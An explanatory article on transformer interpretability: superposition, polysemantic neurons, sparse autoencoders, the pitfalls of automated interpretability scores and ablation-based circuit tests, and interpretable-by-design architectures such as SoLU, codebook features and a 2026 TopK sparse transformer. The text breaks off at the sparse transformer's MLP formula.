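# Transformers designed to be interpretable, and whether sparsity and scale produce legible concepts

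## Why are the concepts inside a transformer hard to read?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. People design a model's architecture and training procedure, and training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them. Anyone with access to the model can look at those numbers, but can tell almost nothing from them about what it has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs by studying its internals. Most researchers in the field analyse finished models. A smaller group changes the architecture or the training so that the transformer's neurons, connections or modules stand for things a person can name. Their designs are based on a particular explanation of why ordinary transformers are hard to read.

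### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream: one running vector per token, which every later layer reads from and adds to. In an attention layer, several attention heads move information between tokens, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from a noun earlier in the sentence. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some details, it computes

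MLP(x) = V · ReLU(Ux)

where x is the residual stream vector at one token. Each row of the matrix U holds the input weights of one neuron. Multiplying that row with x gives a number that is large when x matches the row's pattern, and ReLU replaces the number with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation. Each column of V is a neuron's output vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. Many models use a smoother function than ReLU in the same place.

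The small models in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), trained on children's stories, have five layers, eight attention heads per layer, and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. The version with an MLP four times as wide as the stream has 1,024 neurons per layer. Frontier models have the same basic parts in far greater numbers.

Weights are the entries of matrices such as U and V, and they stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a text, so they vary with the input. For example, the weights encode a procedure for detecting French, and the activations record the result for a given passage. An explanation of the model must cover both.

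During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and its weights are adjusted to lower the loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22%. The loss has no term for readability, so concepts are arranged legibly only if that arrangement helps prediction or is easy for training to reach.

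### What researchers found in the neurons

There was reason to expect, though no guarantee, that concepts would line up with individual neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP. The residual stream gives no such reason for its coordinates. If someone rotates every vector in the stream and adjusts the surrounding weights to undo the rotation, the model behaves as before, even though every coordinate now holds something different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a space as lacking a privileged basis. The hidden layer of an MLP does have one, because ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the values there changes what the layer computes. If the layer has to detect two things independently, giving each its own neuron lets ReLU switch one off without affecting the other.

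*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) connects the early study of single artificial neurons to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the working unit of the nervous system. Some early results were encouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers inspected recurrent networks, an older type of language model, by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation.

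Many other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to a single concept monosemantic. A 2017 article by Olah and colleagues, in an example reprinted in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), showed a neuron in an image classifier that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

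Elhage and colleagues report that neurons that respond to a single concept seem to be rare in large language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using film reviews classed as positive or negative. Among the 30% of neurons most active for each class, more than 60% overlapped. This is weaker evidence of mixing than it looks, because two random sets of that size would overlap by 30%, and the two classes of review share their subject and most of their vocabulary. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a related confound: the inputs that activate a neuron for several concepts may share a word form. A neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks might be detecting the word "bank". Studying attention heads instead of neurons does not avoid the problem, because heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

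### Superposition

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This assumes that each feature is a direction in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis), and that an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions. With more than m features, some directions must overlap, so measuring the activation along one of them also picks up part of the others, which is called interference.

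Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx with only m entries, and the transpose of the same matrix tries to recover the original:

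x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction that the network assigns to feature i, and b is a bias, a learned constant for each output. The loss is the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i. The features are sparse because most concepts are absent from most text, and they vary in importance because some concepts help prediction much more than others. Since the experimenters put the features in, they know exactly what to look for, which nobody does in a real language model.

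With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always keeps the five most important features, one per dimension, and drops the other fifteen. The ReLU version does the same when features are dense. As features become sparser, it starts to keep extra ones, beginning with the less important, and stores them as opposite pairs along a shared axis. When features are sparser still, it puts all of them in superposition. With five features and two dimensions, the ReLU version goes through the same stages. It keeps two perpendicular features and drops three at 0% sparsity, keeps four in two opposite pairs at 80%, and keeps all five in a pentagon at 90%.

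*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how sparsity lets two features share one dimension with little error. Suppose each feature is independently on, with value 1, with probability p, and the two are stored in opposite directions on a single axis, so that h = x₁ − x₂. One ReLU reads the positive side and another the negative side. The network errs only when both features are on, so its expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and treating the other as always absent gives an error of p. Sharing the axis is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 its error is one tenth as large. The nonlinearity matters as much as the sparsity, because the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

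The pentagon is simple enough to show by hand how interference arises and how it is removed. Its five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two places apart. If only feature 1 is on, at full strength, then WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU sets the two negative entries to zero and leaves the true reading of 1 unchanged. A bias of −0.31 on every output removes the two false readings of 0.31, but it also cuts the true reading to 0.69. Trained models compensate by lengthening the directions. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the true reading returns to 1 and the false ones stay at zero.

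| Features on | WᵀWx, directions of length 1 | Output with bias −0.31 | Output with length 1.20, bias −0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (two apart) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The last row shows an error. When features 1 and 3 are on together, the network misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. The corrected settings also weaken faint signals, so a feature at half strength comes out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 disappears. Training leaves these errors in place because they are uncommon. At one of the densities that Elhage and colleagues used for this geometry, each feature is on 5% of the time, so about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and just over 2% contain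 two or more.

Five features is also about the most a plane can hold, but a real residual stream has room for far more. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, gives the lowest possible value for the largest overlap among a given number of directions. For 10,000 directions in 256 dimensions, that value is only about 0.06. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once, so near-perpendicular directions are not enough to make the features recoverable.

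The compressed layer described so far has no neurons in the strict sense, because no nonlinearity acts on h. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network, with 40 ReLU neurons, to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were on at least 30% of the time, each neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all were highly polysemantic. Between those two levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others, so they would seem to represent only one feature to anyone who checked just their strongest activations.

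The same researchers called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. Korznikov and colleagues have since run a similar experiment on a language model. They trained a transformer whose wide MLP layers allow only eight neurons to fire at a time, found its neurons readable, and then trained a dense MLP to imitate one of those layers. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the readable ones. Because they imposed the compression, the experiment shows how compression affects neurons, but how much of it occurs in an ordinary language model still has to be inferred.

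### Other routes to mixed neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular neuron axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition of superposition based on feature directions and on whether a decoder can recover the values, rather than on the responses of single neurons.

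*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that a neuron can also come to represent unrelated features by chance, even when there are ample neurons for every feature. Weights start out random, and one neuron may happen to be the best initial match for two features. Training then strengthens the overlap if something such as regularisation (a penalty on large values) or noise favours concentrating each feature in few neurons. With m neurons, two given features start at the same one with probability 1/m, so n features produce about n²/(2m) colliding pairs. A thousand features among ten thousand neurons give roughly fifty. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of collisions, so adding neurons reduces this kind of mixing slowly.

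Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, return to scarcity and ask how a network divides a limited number of dimensions. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the optimum, a little more capacity would have the same benefit for every feature that shares dimensions. Features with a higher benefit get a whole dimension, and those with a lower benefit get no capacity. In the simplified model that Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly, features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. Here λ is a threshold that depends on how scarce dimensions are, and k is the kurtosis, a statistic that is high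 when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. When k is 3 or less, this range is empty and no features share dimensions. A feature that takes the values +1 or −1 one time in twenty has a kurtosis of 20, so the range runs from about a tenth of λ to λ. On this account, very common and very useful concepts are the most likely to have a clean neuron, while the many rare ones are mixed or lost.

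### Untangling a finished model, or training a clearer one

If features overlap in a finished model, a researcher can try to pull them apart afterwards. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x̂ = D · TopK(Ex + b) + c

E has many more rows than x has entries, and each row scores x for one candidate feature. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of D are the learned directions, b and c are constants, and training makes x̂ as close as possible to x. A transcoder usually has the same form and a different target:

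ŷ = D · TopK(Ex + b) + c

A transcoder takes the input x to a layer, usually an MLP, and is trained to produce an output ŷ close to that layer's output y. It provides a sparse substitute for a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes what is present at one place in the model.

The alternative is interpretability by design, or training a model that is less tangled in the first place. Elhage and colleagues listed both strategies in 2022, along with a hybrid in which changes to the model only make it easier to untangle later. Working on a finished model is attractive because it cannot damage the model's performance, but they foresaw difficulties, since nobody knows how many features to look for and training has already fixed whatever superposition the model contains.

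Since then, concern has grown that the features may be products of the SAE. An SAE will describe any activations as a sparse sum, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the model uses the same pieces. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs held close to their random starting directions score nearly as well on several standard evaluations as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested the concern more directly, on a sparse model whose MLP output is by construction a sum of eight known neuron vectors. They gave an SAE and a transcoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output with a normalised error of only 3.8%, yet the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. By a rough calculation, the same number of random directions would reach about 0.24. The transcoder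 reached 0.709, or about 45 degrees, but the test suited it unusually well because the layer it imitated had nearly the same form as the transcoder. The test covered one layer of one small model, though the transcoder also did better at two other sparsity settings and with two other variants of the method.

Errors also compound when a researcher replaces many layers with sparse stand-ins, such as transcoders, to trace a whole computation in readable terms. The first stand-in is slightly wrong, so the second receives an input that the original layer would never have produced, and adds its own error. A transcoder trained on the original model's activations was not trained on these altered inputs. Even if the error in each layer is small, the chain of replacements may no longer behave like the model under study. A model with readable neurons avoids this problem because a person can directly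 inspect the units that do the computing.

The objection to training models without superposition is that they perform worse. Elhage and colleagues found that penalizing the size of the hidden activations was enough to remove superposition in toy networks, but it raised the loss. They expected the same tradeoff in language models, which store facts about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens and could hardly give each person a neuron. A model with superposition may perform as well as a much larger one whose neurons each represent a single feature. But they added that the real constraint is computation, not the number of neurons. If a machine spent computation only on the neurons that fire, it could split a polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones without any extra computation.

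## How is legibility measured, and how can the measures mislead?

Anyone who trains a model to have readable neurons must show that the neurons are readable, but no standard test exists. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal interpretability, most studies use ad-hoc evaluations, which makes techniques hard to compare. Some measures concern what makes a single unit (a neuron or one of an SAE's learned directions) fire, while others concern how units affect the model's output.

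### Describing a unit and testing the description

In automated interpretability, one language model describes a unit and a second one tests the description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a version called simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The second model is given only the description and predicts the unit's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them imperfect. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use simpler tests. In detection, the second model identifies which texts activate the unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fuzzing, in which the model is given texts with certain tokens marked and determines whether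 every marked token fits the description.

Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection on their sparse transformer. GPT-4o-mini read the texts on which a neuron fired most strongly and wrote a description, such as "loud sounds". It then used only that description to predict whether the neuron fired on each of 20 other texts, ten on which it did and ten on which it did not. If it was right about eight of the first ten and nine of the second, it would score 17 out of 20, or 0.85. Guessing would score 0.5 on average and get 17 or more right about once in 800 attempts. Because 20 texts give only a rough estimate for one neuron, with a standard error of about 0.08, the researchers averaged the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons.

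A description can be much too broad and still score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on thunder, in one text out of 10,000, and the description "loud sounds" fits one text in 100. All ten active texts fit it, and ten random silent texts will on average include only 0.1 that fit it too. The expected score is 0.995, although 99% of the texts that fit the description leave the neuron silent. Bills and colleagues had already noticed that their explanations were too broad. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, add a test in the opposite direction, in which a model writes new texts from the description and the researchers check whether these activate the unit more than random texts do. "Loud sounds" would do badly, because most such texts would contain no thunder. (Whether a neuron for all loud sounds has one meaning or several is a further question, on which researchers disagree.)

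The score also depends on which active texts the test uses. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on texts about thunder and weakly on an equal number of texts about birthdays. The description "thunder" scores 1.0 if the test uses only the texts with the strongest activations, but 0.75 if it draws active texts evenly, because the description then misses five out of ten. Korznikov and colleagues drew active texts in proportion to activation strength, which includes some weak activations but still favours strong ones.

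Even the strongest activations can mislead if they all come from one kind of text. BERT, an older Google language model, produces a vector of 768 numbers for a sentence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the ten sentences with the highest values at a given position in the vector. On questions from the website Quora, position 221 seemed to stand for the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same position described events on particular dates, and in novels they described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

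To find out how common this is, the researchers had two people examine each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for single positions, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four text collections, a position had 2.5 different patterns on average. BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours with a common theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the positions neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream. There was little reason to expect these coordinates to be meaningful, so it is unsurprising that random directions did equally well. Because both rates are high, ten similar sentences are weak evidence of a concept unless the pattern also appears in other collections.

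The testing procedure also affects the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested three types of SAE in two language models, varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. In the smaller model, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For three of the four scores, the ten best units on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Averages were steadier, with mean detection scores in the smaller model between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Averages over many units can therefore support comparisons between models tested with the same procedure, but a selection of the best-scoring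 neurons is weak evidence of legibility.

### Circuits and ablation

Even a good description of when a neuron fires doesn't show what the neuron contributes. To find out, researchers look for the circuit behind a behaviour and count its parts. They choose a task, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, and remove neurons or connections until the task loss reaches a fixed limit. The limit must be the same for every model, because a looser limit gives a smaller circuit. The count also depends on the search for parts to remove, so a large circuit may only mean that the search was poor. Circuit size is central to a dispute over weight-sparse transformers.

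Korznikov and colleagues counted the neurons needed to preserve the probability of a single prediction, rather than to reach a fixed task loss. Their sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". When they kept 11 MLP neurons and set all the others to zero, the model retained 95% of that probability. The model has 40,960 MLP neurons, but only eight per layer can fire on a token, so at most about 400 could fire over the ten words. Of 15 further prompts, 14 retained 95% of their original probability with no more than 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These counts leave out the attention heads, and a circuit found for one sentence may fail on others.

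Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient by removing everything else, and whether it is necessary by removing only the circuit. Removing the 11 neurons lowered the probability of "eat" to about 0.2, whereas removing 11 random neurons made almost no difference. But 0.2 is still high for one word out of a whole vocabulary, so other neurons must also support the prediction.

Researchers remove a neuron by replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. If a neuron in a dense model always has an activation between 1.8 and 2.2, zero ablation sets it to 0. This removes the information in the variation, but it also shifts the residual stream in a way that never happens in normal use, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average, about 2, and removes only the variation. If a neuron in a sparse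 model has an activation of 3 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.003, so the two methods are almost the same. Zero ablation can thus make circuits in a dense model look larger than they are, while hardly affecting those in a sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues used zero ablation, which is reasonable within their sparse model but could bias a comparison with a dense one. Mean ablation can also set a neuron to a value it never takes, such as 0.5 for a neuron that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

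A small circuit can reproduce a model's output without being the mechanism the model uses. Suppose some neurons raise the score of "eat" by 5 and others lower it by 2. A circuit that only raises the score by 3 gives the same answer, but it omits some of the neurons that raise the score and all of those that lower it. Published circuits may also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formally tests whether each of six published circuits preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

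Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test. The researcher first states what information each unit carries, which determines which of its activations should be interchangeable. If a neuron is supposed to signal only that a character is hungry, its activation in the sentence about Jack can be swapped for its activation in a story about a hungry dog. Units that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any text. The researcher then makes all the swaps and measures how much of the model's performance remains. If the neuron also carries Jack's name and the prediction depends on it, the swap will lower performance, whereas ablation would only have confirmed that the neuron matters. Every replacement is also a value that the unit takes on some input. Redwood applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model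 that checks whether parentheses balance. A vague hypothesis passes easily because it allows few swaps, and one that treats the whole model as a single unit always passes because it allows none. A good result therefore means little unless the hypothesis is detailed.

### Human predictions and steering

In automated interpretability, a language model scores the explanations, but the aim is for people to understand the units. In a human prediction test, one group studies an explanation and predicts which texts will activate a unit, or what the model will output. A second group makes the same predictions without the explanation. Boggust and colleagues designed a compact notation for words, word forms and categories, and report that it helped people in user studies build accurate mental models of SAE units. Its descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one standard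 method.

People also find patterns in noise. In the BERT study, the two annotators disagreed about 38% of the random sets. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded only 23 patterns in 40 sets. Tests with human judges therefore need unlabelled random examples mixed in with the real ones.

In steering, researchers set a unit to a chosen value and check whether the output changes as the unit's description predicts. When Korznikov and colleagues set the neuron for hunger to minus five times its activation, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. The result is good evidence of which words the neuron's output vector promotes, but weaker evidence of the neuron's role in ordinary predictions, because ReLU never produces a negative activation.

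A description of a unit can be right about when the unit activates but wrong about its causal effect, or the reverse. A 2023 paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL on both counts. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on when the neurons activated, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

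### Untrained models with high scores

A high score is evidence of learned concepts only if a model that has learned nothing scores lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

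- the trained model;
- the model before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the start and end of the model) left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred.

They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many units as the stream has dimensions, and 32 could be active at once. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random units from each SAE and scored the descriptions, mostly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, and the gap between them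 and the trained version narrowed as models grew. Results were similar with detection scoring, and when the SAEs for two of the models were trained on a billion tokens.

A random network can produce legible units because it still treats each token consistently. One SAE unit in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the word "trainers", whether it means coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. A correct description of that unit is easy to write and predicts its activations well. Heap and colleagues also show that sparse structure can survive random weights. If the input is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz + noise, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, which changes the features' directions but leaves z the same. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers leave open whether the preserved sparsity or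 the added sparsity explains the legible units.

Training made a difference that the average score did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, and some units in the trained models combined a wide spread with a high score. The experiment therefore does not show that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. It did not test neurons in transformers designed to be readable, but the same problem could arise there, since neurons that detect single tokens would raise the average. Scoring an untrained copy of such a transformer would show how much of its score requires training.

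Scores can also mislead when the language model is trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the SAEs mentioned earlier, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a steering benchmark, which tests whether an edit can change one fact, such as moving Paris to Japan, without changing others, such as the language people speak in Paris. Training could still choose components making up as much as 36% of a direction's squared length, and the SAEs were free to learn when each unit should fire. When the researchers fixed the weights that control firing at random values, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7. Automated scores therefore depend on learned firing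 patterns, but they are poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

### Matched baselines

A new design also needs the right dense models for comparison. A model that predicts text badly may have learned only simple features, which are easy to describe, so it may seem clearer just because it does less. A loss-matched comparison rules this out. Width is another confound, because a model with more neurons has less need for superposition. Korznikov and colleagues included both kinds of baseline for their sparse transformer:

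| Model | MLP width relative to residual stream | Automated score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 1× | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, loss-matched | 4× | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, width-matched | 32× | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 32× | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Greater width accounts for some of the improvement, but at equal width the sparse model is still 0.2 ahead. Korznikov and colleagues report that the sparse model scores 43% higher than the loss-matched model. Since guessing gives 0.5, the margin above chance is more informative, and the sparse model's margin is about 3.5 times the loss-matched model's. The test's format may favour sparse models, however. A neuron that fires on a random tenth of all tokens is silent throughout only about 3% of 32-token texts, so the texts on which a dense neuron is silent may be unusual. Simulation avoids this problem because it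 scores activations token by token.

A claim that a design is more interpretable should pass these tests:

1. The design scores higher than loss-matched and width-matched dense models and an untrained copy of itself, over several training runs and several draws of texts.
2. The advantage holds for randomly chosen units, on new text collections, with weak activations and near misses (such as explosions for a thunder neuron) among the test texts.
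3. Its circuits are smaller at the same task loss under both zero and mean ablation, on examples that played no part in the search.
4. A detailed account of what those circuits compute survives causal scrubbing.
5. People given the explanations predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, including the effects of steering within the normal range of activations, better than people without them.

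## Does letting few neurons fire at once make them readable?

A designer can limit how many neurons are active on each token, which researchers call activation sparsity. The limit is meant to discourage superposition, where a feature is spread across several neurons that must be active together. If only a few neurons can be active, spreading out one feature leaves less room for the others, so training should favor giving each feature its own neuron. Designs based on this idea differ mainly in how strictly they enforce the limit.

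### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a mild version. They changed the activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its activation. A common choice in transformers is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies each neuron's input by a number between roughly 0 and 1. In GeLU that number depends only on the neuron's own input. In the softmax linear unit (SoLU) it depends on the whole layer:

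SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax gives neuron i the number exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). These numbers add up to 1, so one neuron can only get more if others get less. SoLU multiplies each input by its softmax value, which turns inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 into about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. It also shrinks a feature more when the feature is spread across several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is about a quarter as long.

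On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which shifts a vector's entries to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard spread. With this addition, SoLU models of up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

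Evaluators spent one or two minutes looking at the texts on which a neuron fired most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. With SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The evaluators saw 60 neurons from each model, so a nine-point difference is about one standard error, and the largest model may not have benefited at all. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so SoLU was not responsible for the whole improvement in the smaller models.

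The normalisation also undid part of what SoLU was for. Multiplying every entry of a vector by the same number makes no difference to its normalised version, and the denominator of the softmax is such a number. So

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

where LN is the layer normalisation. The exponential still favours large inputs, but when no neuron is strongly active, the normalisation scales a faint pattern across many neurons back up. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, far more were unrelated to it after the normalisation than before. The sorting was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the result fits the algebra.

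SoLU may therefore make some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations. The evaluators looked only at strong activations, so they would have missed the hidden features. The researchers later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their test, since a neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to several when weakly active.

### Readable neurons at the same loss

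The performance penalty of plain SoLU suggests that polysemantic neurons help a model perform well. But *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed that small artificial networks can have readable neurons without performing worse. The main task had 512 features, of which about eight were on at a time. A random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, from which a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover them. The researchers switched on one feature at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

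Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one network trained at a high rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, while other networks had mostly polysemantic neurons. A designer might therefore be able to steer training towards a more readable network without increasing the loss.

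Jermyn and colleagues noticed that monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias acts as a threshold, so weak interference from other features does not make the neuron fire. The researchers therefore started every bias near −1, when typical inputs were only about 0.125. At first no neuron fired, which would normally stop training because a silent ReLU neuron receives no gradient to update its weights. To solve this, they slowly pulled the biases towards zero, lowering the thresholds until neurons began to fire. The networks then became mostly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, which together made a broad correction to the output.

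The result depends on having enough neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss than the others, and with more than 512 they had a slightly lower one. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs, so we can't tell whether it has enough neurons. Monosemantic neurons also nearly disappeared when the average number of active features reached twice the number of input dimensions. In a harder task, the negative starting bias worked reliably only if the pull towards zero was slower.

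### Switching features fully on or off

In SoLU models, small activations could carry hidden information. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) rules this out by allowing no small activations. The researchers took trained transformers and inserted a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, at the output of attention heads or MLP layers. For each token, the model selects the k codes closest in direction to the activation vector and replaces the vector with their unweighted sum, so each code is either on or off. The researchers then continued training the whole model so that it could adapt to the restriction.

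They tested the method on sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which could be followed by ten others. A four-layer transformer read the states as two-digit numbers, one digit per token. Its MLP layers had 128 neurons each, far fewer than the 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it. Codes for particular states were right 97.1% of the time they fired, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall (the share of a state's occurrences detected). When the researchers replaced the active codes in the MLP layers with those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's successors. This is good evidence that the model used the codes as their descriptions implied.

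But this model was much worse at the task. It had one active code per codebook, so each MLP layer could pass on only one of 10,000 vectors, or about 13 bits per token. Only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were allowed by the machine's rules, compared with 96.8% for the original transformer. With 128 active codes per codebook, the figure rose to 95.8%, but a person would then have to make sense of 128 codes at once from each codebook instead of one.

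The same tradeoff appeared in a 410-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia. Its loss rose from 2.41 without codebooks to 2.74 with eight active codes at each attention head, about the same as the loss of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Codebooks on the MLP layers raised the loss to 3.03 with 100 active codes per layer, and to 2.57 with 16 codebooks per layer and 64 active codes in each. Tamkin and colleagues could still steer the text towards a topic such as dragons by switching on the relevant codes.

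### The Sparse Transformer of 2026

Korznikov and colleagues keep a hard limit on the number of active neurons but allow each one to fire at any strength. Their Sparse Transformer computes

MLP(x) = V · TopK(ReLU(Ux))

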